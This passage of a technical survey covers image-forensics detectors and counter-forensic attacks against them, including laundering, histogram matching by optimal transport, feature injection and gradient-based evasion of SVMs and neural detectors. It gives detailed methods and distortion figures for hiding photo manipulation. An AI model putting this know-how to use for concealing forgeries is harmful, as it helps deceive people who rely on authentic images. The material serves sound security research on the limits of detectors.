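These results agree closely, but they all come from the same source of photographs. Each detector was also tested only on the operation and setting it was trained on. For example, a detector trained on enlargement by 1.3 was not tested on 1.1, and Chen and colleagues trained a new SVM for each size of median filter. The tests show that the features separate the two classes very well when nothing else varies. The editor of the street photograph would probably have used another camera, saved the result as a JPEG and chosen whatever filter setting looked best.

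### Compression and noise

Barni and colleagues also tested their enlargement detector on images that had been processed further, without training it on such images. Its accuracy was 0.99 after JPEG compression at quality 98, 0.98 at quality 95, 0.94 at quality 90 and 0.90 at quality 85, which is still a fairly high setting for a picture on the web.

Random noise reduced accuracy more, though it was too faint to see in most pictures. As its standard deviation rose from about half a grey level to just over one, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84, 0.79 and then 0.74. Independent noise weakens the dependence between neighbouring pixels that enlargement creates.

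With an accuracy of 0.74, the detector could be missing 52% of enlarged images with no false alarms, or flagging 52% of pristine images and missing no enlarged ones. The second case would be far worse for the picture agency, since the detector would flag over 5,000 pristine pictures. When papers report robustness as accuracy alone, readers can't tell which error has grown.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated and manipulated images, reports lower accuracy as JPEG quality falls from 90 to 50, and attributes this to the loss of fine detail that many detectors rely on. At quality 50, the detector FPD still classified about 74% to 85% of images from three of the harder generators correctly, so the drop in accuracy varies a good deal by generator.

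### When test images differ from training images

Accuracy can fall after compression for two reasons. Compression may have destroyed part of the trace, so that any detector would do worse, or the trace may survive in a form that the detector never met in training. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, use two measures from research on hidden messages that separate these. The intrinsic difficulty of a set of images is the error rate of a detector that trained on images of the same kind. The regret is the extra error due to training on something else:

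regret(S, T) = error(train on S, test on T) − error(train on T, test on T)

If a detector trained on uncompressed photographs has a 10% error rate on JPEG files, and one trained on JPEG files has a 4% error rate, the intrinsic difficulty is 4% and the regret is 6 percentage points. More suitable training images could remove the regret but not the intrinsic difficulty. Barni and colleagues suggest retraining their detector on compressed or noisy images but did not do so, so their figures do not show how much of the fall was avoidable.

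Mismatch matters especially for SPAM features because the processing inside a camera affects the same statistics as an editor's filter. Abecidan and colleagues plotted residuals from two versions of one raw photograph. Denoising made neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign, while sharpening made them tend to have opposite signs. An SVM trained only on photographs with little denoising may therefore raise a false alarm on a picture from a camera that denoises heavily. According to earlier work they cite, even a small difference in JPEG quality between training and test images can substantially harm detection.

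Recent tests on more realistic forgeries show how large the effect can be. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, replaced or edited the background behind the main subject in 2,485 photographs to produce a benchmark of 25,624 images. Seven published detectors that had trained on other data had areas between 0.504 and 0.745. With thresholds chosen by F1 score, a common criterion, four of the seven flagged almost every image, because a detector that flags everything gets a high F1 score when more than half the images are manipulated, as they were here. With a criterion that balances the two errors, the detectors raised false alarms on 7% to 29% of authentic images and missed 33% to 79% of the manipulated ones.

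After further training on the benchmark's own images, the best of these detectors reached an area under the curve of about 0.95. The images therefore did contain usable traces, and much of the earlier failure was regret, meaning error that a better-trained detector could have avoided. On images from generators left out of the training set, the strongest detectors' areas were about 0.04 to 0.06 lower.

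Uluirmak and Kurban also made authentic control images by putting photographs through the same processing as the forgeries without changing their content. A detector of AI-generated images flagged 35% of untouched photographs but 94% of controls that had passed through part of an image generator, so it was responding to the processing rather than the replaced background. The first release of the benchmark stored authentic photographs in a lossless format and all the controls as JPEGs. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as format and size, flagged every control but only 30% of the authentic photographs. They fixed this by saving all versions of a picture in the same format and quality.

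Hand-designed features have similar limits. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis...*, built a detector that measures how an image responds to recompression at several qualities. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.708 on a separate collection of spliced images and 0.499, or chance, on images in which one part had been copied onto another. Mandala included the copied images as a check because they should contain no mismatch in compression.

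### Why success rate does not rank detectors

Once there is an attacker, the error that matters most is the missed detection. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated images that the attack turns from detected to undetected. If a detector misses a fraction P_md without any attack, and the attack succeeds on a fraction s of the rest, the missed detection rate under attack is

P_md + (1 − P_md)s

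If a detector misses 10% of manipulated images before any attack, and the attack succeeds on a fraction s = 0.8 of the rest, the missed-detection rate under attack is 82%. Laundering may leave s well below 1, but an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector can usually bring s close to 1, whichever detector is used.

For each of the four operations, Chen and colleagues' detectors missed no manipulated images without an attacker and all 600 with one. Barni and colleagues attacked 100 images for each of their three operations and succeeded every time. Lorch and colleagues succeeded on 97% to 100% of their images, and could evade detection on the rest by adjusting the attack's settings. Neural networks are just as vulnerable. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, attacked twenty detectors of AI-generated images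 with changes of at most 8 grey levels per pixel and reduced the accuracy of every detector to below 2%.

For the picture agency, this would be worse than a drop in accuracy. If the editors of all 100 filtered pictures evaded the detector, it would still flag 495 pictures, all of them pristine.

Nearly every detector fails against such an attacker, so the success rate does not show which detector is more secure. Barni and colleagues therefore compare detectors by how much the attacker has to change the image. Larger changes are more likely to damage the picture visibly or leave traces of their own.

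### Measuring the distortion

Distortion compares the manipulated image just before the attack with the same image after it. The original photograph does not enter into it. For an image with M pixels, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1/M) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the grey levels of pixel i before and after the attack. Lorch and colleagues report its square root, which they call L2 distortion. Chen and colleagues use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

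PSNR = 10 log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Suppose an attack changes one pixel in ten by one grey level. One tenth of the squared differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the MSE is 0.1. Its square root is about 0.32, and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/0.1), or about 58 dB.

| Change to the image | MSE | Square root of MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel in 100, by 1 level | 0.01 | 0.10 | 68.1 dB |
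| One pixel in 10, by 1 level | 0.1 | 0.32 | 58.1 dB |
| Every pixel, by 1 level | 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| Every pixel, by 8 levels | 64 | 8 | 30.1 dB |

The last row gives the maximum change that Hashmi and colleagues allowed their attacks to make to an image. They counted how many attacks succeeded within that limit, whereas the attacks on SPAM detectors were designed to succeed with as little change as possible. Barni and colleagues' attack on the enlargement detector had an average MSE of 0.10 and changed 9.5% of the pixels, much like the worked example. The weakest random noise in their robustness test had an MSE of about 0.3, three times as much, yet the same detector was still right 87% of the time. A small change in a chosen direction can therefore fool a detector when a larger random change usually does not, so a robustness test with random noise is a poor guide to security.

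Changes with the same MSE can differ in visibility. Changing one pixel in a thousand by 10 levels also gives an MSE of 0.1, but the isolated dots might be noticeable in a clear sky. An average MSE from one paper can be converted only approximately for comparison with an average PSNR from another. For example, two images with MSEs of 0.1 and 0.4 have PSNRs of 58.1 and 52.1 dB, which average 55.1 dB, while their average MSE of 0.25 corresponds to 54.2 dB.

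### The safety margin

An attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes leaves the image barely on the pristine side of the boundary. If a website then recompresses the image, or the examiner uses a slightly different threshold, it may be classified as manipulated again. The attacker can avoid this by moving the score further past the boundary, by a distance called the safety margin. The margin also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate detector, because the real detector's boundary may be in a different place.

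Pushing an image further past the detector's decision boundary distorts it more. Chen and colleagues convert the SVM's score into a probability that the image is manipulated, with 0.5 at the boundary, and stop the attack when it falls to a chosen value. For the 3 × 3 median filter, the average PSNR was 56.8 dB when they stopped at 0.5 and 54.2 dB when they stopped at 0.1, so stopping at 0.1 produced roughly 1.8 times as much squared error.

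Raw scores from different classifiers are on different scales, so a margin of 0.2 can be large for one and negligible for another. Lorch and colleagues solve this by setting the margin from the scores of pristine images. At a margin of 50, the attacked image must score at least as high as half of the pristine images. At a margin of 0, it only has to cross the decision boundary.

Under this definition, the margin also measures the false alarm rate an analyst would have to accept to block an attack. If the analyst tightens the threshold until the detector rejects 1% of pristine images, an attacker needs a margin of at least 1 to get through. To block an attack with a margin of 50, the analyst would have to reject half of all pristine images.

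The choice of margin can reverse a comparison between detectors. One defence that Lorch and colleagues tested required more distortion to evade than an ordinary SVM at margin 0, but less at margins of 1 and above. Someone who saw only the margin-0 result would choose the wrong detector against a cautious attacker, who aims for a larger margin.

### Reading the measures together

A detector can achieve a low missed detection rate under attack by flagging every image, so the false alarm rate has to be reported too. When Hashmi and colleagues allowed only 1% of generated images to pass as authentic, most of the detectors they tested cleared almost no genuine photographs. These included the strongest detector, whose accuracy was 93%.

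Measuring an attack's effect also requires the missed detection rate without the attack. If a detector misses 40% of manipulated images under attack, the attack may have caused most of those misses or almost none, depending on whether the detector missed 5% or 38% without it.

Distortion is hard to interpret without the success rate, because researchers usually average it over only the images on which the attack succeeded. Suppose an attack gets 90 easy images past a detector with a root mean squared error of 0.2 each, and 10 difficult ones with an error of 1.0 each. Its average is 0.28. A weaker attack that fails on the 10 difficult images would have an average of 0.20 and look more efficient. The success rate is also hard to interpret without the distortion, since any attack can succeed if it may change the image without limit.

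All these figures depend on what the attacker knew. When Barni and colleagues aimed their attack at an ordinary SVM, it fooled that SVM every time but never fooled the combined detector they had built as a defence. When they aimed it at the combined detector, it succeeded every time.

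## Attacks that do not need the classifier

An attacker who has the detector's classifier can search directly for the smallest edit that changes its decision. The editor of the street photograph probably doesn't have the classifier. They may know only that somebody might run a detector, or they may know which trace it looks for or which features it computes. Any of this is enough to attempt an attack, and the more the editor knows, the less the attack has to degrade the picture.

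### Laundering

An editor who knows nothing about the detector can still recompress the picture, add noise or shrink it. These operations change the small differences between neighbouring pixels that forensic features count, so they can hide the trace of an earlier filter.

Mild laundering is not a very reliable way to evade detection. In the robustness tests on the enlargement detector, the detector missed at most 20% of the enlarged images after JPEG compression at quality 85, and at most 52% after the strongest noise.

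Heavier processing erases more of the traces that detectors use. Barni and colleagues report in their 2018 overview that a basic post-processing step is very effective even against SVM detectors trained on rich sets of features, though they give no error rates. Resizing and cropping are a particular problem for detectors of double JPEG compression, which rely on the 8 × 8 blocks of the two saves lining up. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi point out in *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples* that geometric processing misaligns these blocks.

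Laundering limits what the editor can claim about the file afterwards. If the editor recompresses the street photograph as a JPEG and then saves it as an uncompressed bitmap, the bitmap still carries traces of the JPEG step. In an example from Böhme and Kirchner, compression at quality 60 leaves the frequency coefficients clustered at multiples of 10, and rounding the pixels usually isn't enough to fill the gaps, even when the step size is only 2. The laundered picture can pass for something found on the web, but an examiner can easily refute the claim that it came straight from the camera. Laundering also affects only the pixel statistics. Böhme and Kirchner note that an examiner may still find inconsistent lighting in a copy as coarse as a scanned newspaper photograph.

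### Filling the gaps in a histogram

An editor who knows which trace the detector looks for can do less damage. In 2010, Cao and colleagues published an attack that prevents the gaps and peaks of contrast enhancement by adding random noise before the software rounds the new grey levels. Böhme and Kirchner write it as

f\*(x) = f(x) + n

where x is the original grey level, f is the enhancement curve, and n is a random number drawn afresh for each pixel from a bell curve centred on zero.

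Applying the curve f(x) = 255 × (x / 255)^0.8 to a photograph with about 1,000 pixels at each dark level moves level 1 to 3.03, level 2 to 5.27 and level 3 to 7.29. Rounding then puts about 1,000 pixels at 3, none at 4 and about 1,000 at 5. If noise of standard deviation 1 is added before rounding, about a quarter of the pixels from level 1 and nearly a fifth of those from level 2 land on 4. The counts at 3, 4 and 5 become roughly 420, 430 and 470, which fills the gap. Adding noise convolves the histogram, so each count becomes a weighted average of the counts around it. *Contrast Enhancement Estimation for Digital Image Forensics* (2017) uses the same fact to recover the enhancement curve from a finished picture.

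The attack worked very well against Stamm and Liu's histogram test. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of 693 natural images, the test caught every ordinary contrast enhancement, whatever the curve. With the noise added, it caught few at that threshold and none at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms. The PSNR between the enhanced picture with and without the attack was about 47.5 dB, an MSE of about 1.2, which is a change of roughly one grey level per pixel.

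However, the noise also weakens the dependence between neighbouring pixels, as do the hidden messages that Pevný and colleagues designed the SPAM features to catch. The attack repairs the histogram but may well make the picture easier to flag with a detector that examines neighbouring pixels.

The analyst can also switch to statistics of pixel pairs, as De Rosa, Fontani and colleagues (2015), in *Second-order Statistics Analysis to Cope with Contrast Enhancement Counter-Forensics*, did with a table of how often two grey levels occur together. Ravi, Subramanyam and Emmanuel, in *ACE*, then attacked both kinds of test at once. Starting from an original X and its enhanced version φ(X), they look for the image Y that minimises

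(w₁/2)‖Y − X‖² + (w₂/2)‖Y − φ(X)‖² + TV(Y)

The first term keeps Y near the original, and the second keeps it near the enhanced picture so that it still looks enhanced. TV is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels. Reducing it smooths away the jumps that leave gaps in the statistics. On 5,000 photographs with gamma correction, the attack lowered a histogram test's detection rate from 96% to 0.3% and the pair-based detector's from 89% to 29%, with about 10% false alarms in the second case. When the enhancement was histogram stretching instead, the pair-based detector still caught 45%.

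To achieve this, Ravi and colleagues accepted an average PSNR of about 38 dB, which corresponds to roughly nine times the squared error of the simple noise attack. They chose the weights by experiment to work well against these two detectors and did not retrain the pair-based detector on attacked images. Because total variation is a sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, lowering it must shift the counts in the SPAM features, which neither detector used.

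Noise can also fill the gaps that JPEG compression leaves among the frequency coefficients. In camera images most of these coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a tail on each side. An attack by Stamm and colleagues estimates this distribution from the clustered coefficients, then spreads them out to match it. Böhme and Kirchner describe a test on 244 images in which a detector of earlier compression still recognised 4% of the images compressed at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. The original paper did not report the false alarm rate, which makes the 4% hard to interpret. The detector might flag the same share of images that had never been compressed.

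An attacker can use the same knowledge to add a trace. *Attacking contrast enhancement forensics in digital images* describes forging peaks and gaps in the histogram of a chosen region. These forged peaks and gaps can hide the difference in contrast history that some detectors use to find a pasted object.

### Breaking the periodic pattern of resizing

Resizing is harder to disguise than contrast enhancement because its trace repeats. The software computes each new pixel from nearby original pixels, with weights that depend on where the new pixel falls between them. When a picture is enlarged to 105% of its size, 21 new pixels cover the space of 20 original ones, so the weights repeat every 21 pixels along each row. A detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and looks for peaks in the Fourier transform of the prediction errors. It can combine evidence from hundreds of repetitions,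 so the trace is hard to hide with a little noise.

Kirchner and Böhme's attack therefore goes after the repetition itself. It replaces the ordinary resizing step with two parallel paths:

1. A median filter extracts the coarse content of the picture. Subtracting this from the picture leaves the fine detail.
2. The software resizes the fine detail, but shifts the position from which it computes each new pixel by a small random amount. The weights then vary irregularly instead of cycling.
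3. The software resizes the whole picture in the normal way and applies a median filter to the result. A median is not a weighted sum, so this breaks the linear relation between neighbours that the detector depends on.
4. It adds the two results and rounds them.

Random shifts would make sharp edges look jagged, so the attack uses an edge detector to reduce the shifts near edges. It reduces horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so that vertical jitter doesn't distort a horizontal edge.

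In experiments on up to 200 images, with the detector set to allow 1% false alarms, the attack greatly reduced the detection of enlargement, rotation and moderate shrinking. The detector still caught about 10% to 20% of the attacked images, a considerable risk for an attacker who needs a single image to pass. The attack also changed the images much more than the contrast attack did, with an average PSNR of 30 to 40 dB for scaling and about 40 dB for rotation. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to changing every pixel by about eight grey levels.

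Böhme and Kirchner suspect that the attack leaves new traces. The median filter is an obvious possible source, and the detector in the street photograph example looks for median filtering. An early attack that hides the edges of JPEG blocks with a median filter followed by faint noise has the same problem. It conceals even plainly visible compression from a detector that uses a single measure of blockiness, but when Böhme and Kirchner wrote, nobody had tested it against a detector of median filtering.

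There are also separate attacks that hide the traces of median filtering. One, by Fontani and Barni in *Hiding Traces of Median Filtering in Digital Images*, doesn't need to recompress the picture. But an editor can't simply apply one attack after another. According to *Camera Obscura*, hiding one trace can make others worse, and several attacks together can ruin the picture. Böhme and Kirchner also expect that combining all the known single-trace attacks would not produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with each other.

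### Moving grey levels at least cost

An editor who knows that the detector uses only the histogram does not need to know which property of the histogram it tests, because the editor can give the forgery the entire histogram of a pristine photograph. Barni, Fontani and Tondi (2012) proposed this approach in *A universal technique to hide traces of histogram-based manipulations*.

Suppose an image has eight pixels, four at grey level 100 and four at 102. Its counts on levels 100, 101 and 102 are (4, 0, 4), and the empty level 101 is a sign of editing. A pristine image has the counts (3, 2, 3). The editor can match it by raising one pixel from 100 to 101 and lowering one from 102 to 101. Two of the eight pixels change by one level each, so the MSE is 2/8 = 0.25. The editor could also get the same counts by moving one pixel from 100 to 102 and two from 102 to 101, but the squared changes would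 then be 4, 1 and 1, for an MSE of 6/8 = 0.75.

Finding the cheapest route is a transport problem, a type of problem that mathematicians first studied for moving piles of earth. Let n(i, j) be the number of pixels that move from level i to level j, h the forgery's histogram, h\* the target histogram and M the number of pixels. The editor minimises

(1/M) Σ n(i, j) (i − j)², summed over all i and j

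subject to two conditions. The pixels leaving or staying at each level i must add up to h(i), and the pixels arriving or staying at each level j must add up to h\*(j).

For a real photograph this involves 256 × 256 unknowns, but a simple greedy rule solves it. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, use this rule, which A. J. Hoffman proposed in 1963. It fills the darkest level of the target with the darkest pixels of the forgery. When a target level is full, it moves on to the next one, and when a source level runs out, it takes pixels from the next source level. In the example, three pixels stay at 100, the fourth goes to 101, one pixel from 102 fills the remaining place at 101, and the other three stay at 102. The number of steps is at most the number of source levels plus the number of target levels, so at most 512 for an ordinary grey picture.

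The rule is optimal because its moves never cross. If one pixel moves from 100 to 102 while another moves from 102 to 101, their squared changes add up to 5. Swapping their destinations gives 100 to 101 and 102 to 102, for a total of 1. For squared error, as for any convex function of the distance moved, uncrossing two moves never increases the total. Barni and Tondi also prove that the rule minimizes the largest change to any single pixel.

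Any detector that uses only the histogram then gives the attacked picture the same score as the pristine photograph, and changing or retraining the classifier doesn't help. The attack fails only if the detector raises a false alarm on the pristine photograph, so an analyst can catch more attacked pictures only by accepting proportionally more false alarms.

*A Universal Attack Against Histogram-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Fontani and Tondi, 2013) describes an attack that makes a manipulated image's histogram practically identical to that of an untouched image. The attack doesn't fit the histogram to a statistical model, so it doesn't depend on whether such a model is right. In tests, it countered the detection of contrast enhancement and of splicing, where part of one picture is inserted into another, and largely preserved the picture's appearance.

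### How cheap the best attack can be

Barni, Fontani and Tondi showed that the attack works. Most earlier attacks used rules of thumb, with no proof that less distortion would not suffice. In *Optimal counterforensics for histogram-based forensics*, Comesana-Alfaro and Perez-Gonzalez (2013) derived the change that fools a given histogram-based detector with the least distortion, for any convex distortion measure, including MSE. They used it to defeat a well-known detector of double JPEG compression.

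The optimum is harder to find when the set of histograms that the detector accepts is not convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable histograms may be unacceptable. An important case is detectors based on Benford's law, which look at the first digits of the JPEG coefficients. In camera images, 1 is more common than 2, 2 is more common than 3, and so on, but a second compression disturbs this pattern. Comesana and Perez-Gonzalez (2014), in *The optimal attack to histogram-based forensic detectors is simple(x)*, solved this case with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation. Pasquini, Comesana-Alfaro and colleagues (2014) also treated first digits as a transport problem and found a near-optimal solution.

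The simplex algorithm can be very slow on large problems, and the first-digit attack has to solve a larger version of the original problem. *Towards Optimum Counterforensics of Multiple Significant Digits Using Majorisation-Minimisation* (Balado and Silvestre, 2018) raises this objection and proposes a method that scales better and can also repair the second and later digits.

Barni and Tondi approach the same question from the analyst's side. They define the security margin as the largest average distortion at which an analyst who uses only the histogram can reliably tell two sources of images apart. They prove that it equals the least average distortion needed to transport one histogram onto the other. If the attacker is allowed more distortion than this, the analyst loses however large the image is. The theorem assumes very long sequences of independent pixels, and the pixels in real photographs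 are not independent. It still holds if the analyst and the attacker know the pristine source only from samples.

They illustrate the difference between security and robustness with a two-valued source. Suppose pristine images have 70% white pixels and 30% black ones, while manipulated images are half white and half black. An attacker who turns 20% of all pixels from black to white makes a manipulated image indistinguishable from a pristine one. Noise that flips each pixel with a probability of 20% changes just as many pixels on average but leaves the image half white and half black, so the analyst can still recognise it as manipulated.

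For two histograms of the same general shape, such as two bell curves, the margin in squared error has a simple form:

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean grey level and σ the standard deviation. If contrast enhancement widened the standard deviation from 40 to 48, restoring the old histogram would cost an MSE of 64, and it would also undo the enhancement. The attacker therefore does better to search a large collection for a pristine photograph that already has a similar mean and spread. The remaining work is then mostly filling gaps and levelling peaks, as in the eight-pixel example.

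### The same histogram in different places

The transport plan determines how many pixels move between levels, but not which ones. For example, the eight pixels could form the row 100, 100, 100, 100, 102, 102, 102, 102, with a small edge in the middle. The editor can change the two pixels at the edge, which gives 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 102, or one pixel on each side away from the edge, which gives 100, 101, 100, 100, 102, 102, 101, 102. Both edited rows have the counts (3, 2, 3) and an MSE of 0.25.

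Subtracting each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it gives 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0 for the first row, which is a softened edge, and −1, 1, 0, −2, 0, 1, −1 for the second, which looks like noise. SPAM features can distinguish the two rows, although a histogram test can't. An attacker can choose to put the changes where people are least likely to notice them, but the transport problem does not preserve the relations between neighbours. The guarantee therefore fails once the analyst looks at pairs of pixels, which is why De Rosa and colleagues turned to pairs.

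Histogram matching is still useful as a finishing step. *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images* (2024) describes an attack that hides forgeries in radar images by replacing the images' natural speckle noise. This slightly shifts the distribution of pixel values, so the last step restores the histogram that the forged image had before the attack. In the paper's experiments, existing detectors for locating spliced areas no longer found the forged area.

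The transport method doesn't extend easily to SPAM features. Changing one pixel's value lowers one histogram entry and raises another, but it alters many triplet counts at once, and changes to different pixels can affect the same counts. Even if an attacker knows which 686 feature values they want, there may be no image that has exactly those values and still looks like the forgery. Barni and colleagues describe mapping features back to pixels as a general difficulty for attacks that work directly on the features.

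### Feature injection

The way around it is to change the pixels and watch the feature. Iuliani, Rossetto and colleagues (2014), in *Image counter-forensics based on feature injection*, choose an authentic image y with the desired history and adjust the forgery until its feature has the same value. They minimise

Φ(z) = |f(z) − f(y)|

where f computes the feature and z is the picture under adjustment, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the forgery, 5 grey levels in their tests. The attacker doesn't need to know how f works, only to have a program that returns its value. Nor do they need the detector's threshold, because the detector accepts y and so should accept any image with the same feature value.

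To decide which pixels to change, the attack raises one pixel at a time slightly and measures how much the feature changes. This gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the feature changes fastest. For a 512 × 512 image, a single estimate takes more than 262,000 computations of the feature. Iuliani and colleagues therefore cut the image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, attack each block separately, and reassemble them. This works if the feature of the whole image is close to the average over its blocks. For the three features they tested, this approximation had an average relative error of between 11% and 14% at this block size.

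The attacker corrects for that error by giving each block a target beyond f(y), so that the reassembled picture overshoots. Some blend of the forgery and the overshooting picture has exactly the right value, and the attacker finds it by repeatedly halving the interval between them. The attacker also undoes the changes in the smoothest areas first, where people notice them most.

The tests compared 100 attacked images per feature with genuine uncompressed photographs from a Nikon camera. The features measured the sensor noise of that particular camera, the pattern left by colour interpolation, and the absence of JPEG compression. Each attacked image had its own target photograph, since a hundred forgeries with the same feature value would be suspicious. The attacker's ideal is an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, at which the detector can't tell attacked images from genuine ones.

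| Trace to imitate | Feature injection: area | PSNR | Earlier attack: area | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise of the Nikon | 0.51 | 54.3 dB | 0.56 | 63.4 dB |
| Colour interpolation | 0.51 | 51.7 dB | 0.25 to 0.98 | 45.9 to 49.7 dB |
| No compression (after JPEG quality 80) | 0.59 | 42.8 dB | 0.78 | 41.7 dB |
| No compression (after JPEG quality 60) | 0.62 | 41.3 dB | 0.79 | 40.9 dB |
| No compression (after JPEG quality 40) | 0.69 | 38.1 dB | 0.80 | 40.6 dB |

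For colour interpolation, the earlier attack recomputes the pattern with one of three interpolation filters. Two of them gave an area of 0.98, so the detector recognised nearly all the results. The third gave 0.25, meaning the attacked pictures tended to look more genuine than the genuine ones. Böhme and Kirchner noticed the same excess in an experiment with this kind of attack and warn that it can arouse suspicion. Feature injection avoids the problem because it targets the value of a real photograph rather than the strongest possible trace.

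Injection was less successful with JPEG compression, particularly at low quality. At quality 40, the detector could still partly separate the two groups, even though injection distorted the pictures more than the earlier attack did. For sensor noise, injection also changed the picture more than the earlier attack and was only slightly better at concealment.

The method is not guaranteed to reach its target, because the gradient estimate can be poor when the feature is noisy. It also controls only one feature value. In the colour interpolation test, the pictures had gone through a 7 × 7 median filter, and the attack was not designed to hide this from a median-filtering detector. Iuliani and colleagues leave injecting several features at once to future work.

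SPAM features would make this much harder, because the attacker would have to control 686 numbers with far too little data per block. A 16 × 16 pixel block contains only 208 left-to-right triplets, fewer than the 343 possible kinds, so most of its counts would be zero or close to it. The attacker also doesn't need to match a particular authentic image, since any point on the pristine side of the boundary would do, but finding the nearest one requires knowledge of the classifier.

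## Attacks by someone who knows the classifier

Suppose the editor of the street photograph gets hold of the median-filter detector itself, with its 686 SPAM features, its support vectors and their weights. The editor can then look for the image that differs least from the forgery among all those that the detector accepts. Let I be the forgery, J a candidate image, f(J) its feature vector and d the SVM's score, which is positive for manipulated images. The editor wants to

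minimise MSE(I, J) subject to d(f(J)) ≤ −ν

where ν is the safety margin, either zero or a positive number.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, fix the largest change the attacker will accept and look for the lowest score within that limit, rather than looking for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. They argue that an analyst who tightens the threshold slightly can catch an image that has only just crossed the boundary, so a sensible attacker goes as far past it as the limit allows. With either approach, the attacker has to find out which small changes lower the score.

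An attacker could also start from an image that the detector accepts and move it towards the forgery, staying just within what the detector accepts. Iuliani and colleagues mention this approach, which comes from watermarking research, but think a good starting image is generally very difficult to find. The attacks below all start from the forgery.

### Lowering the score in feature space

The problem is easiest if the attacker can change the features directly and ignore the pixels. In a linear SVM, the score is d(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. The boundary is flat, and the shortest way to it is at right angles:

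x\* = x − d(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a classifier with two features, w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the point x = (1, 1) has a score of 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The formula subtracts 5/25 of w, which is (0.6, 0.8), and the new point (0.4, 0.2) has a score of 0. This is the shortest move that reaches the boundary.

With a Gaussian kernel the boundary is curved, so the attacker moves in small steps and checks the slope of the score before each one. Biggio and colleagues give the slope as

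∇d(x) = −2γ Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) (x − xᵢ)

and the attacker moves in the opposite direction. Each manipulated support vector pushes the point away and each pristine one pulls it closer, while very distant examples count for almost nothing. If a step takes the point beyond the permitted distance from the forgery, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

A narrow kernel can mislead this procedure. In the earlier example, the photograph lay at a squared distance of 0.1 from one manipulated example and 0.3 from one pristine example. With γ = 10, the manipulated example exerts a push of 2.33 and the pristine one a pull of 0.55. With γ = 100, the push is only 0.003 and the pull is practically zero. Biggio and colleagues use steps of a fixed length, so a weak slope does not stop the attack, but the slope now leads away from the manipulated example without leading toward the pristine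 images. The point can drift into an empty region where every kernel value is close to zero and the score is close to the constant b. If b is negative, the detector accepts the point even though it resembles no photograph. If b is positive, the attack gets stuck while the detector still classifies the point as manipulated.

Biggio and colleagues add a mimicry term to their attack, which rewards points close to many known legitimate examples. They illustrate it with a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. Without the mimicry term, the attack quickly turned a three into an image that the SVM accepted as a seven, although it barely looked like a seven. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

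They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, which count how often certain keywords occur in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removing them can corrupt the file. With the threshold set for 0.5% false alarms, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel withstood more additions. Mimicry made the attack on the linear SVM less efficient because it took a less direct route. It made the attack on the Gaussian SVM considerably more successful, because plain descent had been stopping at files that the detector still rejected.

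Evasion attacks easily fool models other than SVMs, including neural networks, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, according to Han and Rubinstein (2017) in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*.

### Feature vectors that belong to no image

An attacker can raise the keyword count of a PDF file by adding keywords, but can't change SPAM features independently, because they constrain one another. For example, a diagonal step in an image is a horizontal step followed by a vertical one, so if 10% of horizontal neighbours and 10% of vertical neighbours differ, at most about 20% of diagonal neighbours can differ. Counts also can't be negative. Gradient descent in feature space doesn't enforce these constraints, so it may end at a feature vector that no image has.

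Pixel values must also be whole numbers. If an attack adds 0.3 to every pixel, the whole change is rounded away when the file is saved. Tondi (2018), in *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, found that rounding tends to erase the small changes that existing attacks make against neural networks. Her solution is to minimise the change in whole pixel values from the start. Lorch and colleagues note that few attacks in the general machine-learning literature produce whole-number images. They cite work by Bonnet and others, who found that rounding after every step is better than rounding once at the end, because later steps can then correct earlier rounding errors.

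Detectors based on the histogram of JPEG frequency coefficients are easier to attack in this respect. Nowroozi explains that the attacker can convert between those coefficients and pixels in both directions, and can therefore control the damage to the picture while changing the features.

### Choosing the features first and the pixels afterwards

Marra, Poggi and colleagues (2015), in *Counter-forensics in machine learning based forgery detection*, attacked a detector that filters out an image's content and summarises the small patterns that remain, much as SPAM features do. They first found a feature vector that was close to the forgery's and that the classifier accepted. They then searched for pixel values whose features came as close as possible to that vector.

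Nowroozi calls it suboptimal to target the nearest acceptable point in feature space and then look for the image that best matches it. That image may differ from the forgery more than some other acceptable image does. Its features may also fall short of the target and remain on the manipulated side of the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues suggest a variation for features that are hard to convert back into an image. The attacker changes the actual image after every step so that its features come as close as possible to the next point, instead of computing the whole route first and then looking for an image with the final features. Each step then starts from features that a real image has.

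Marra and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knew. They found their strategy quite effective, especially when the attacker already knew the detector well. In one version, the attacker knew only the feature space and had to guess the classifier and its training data.

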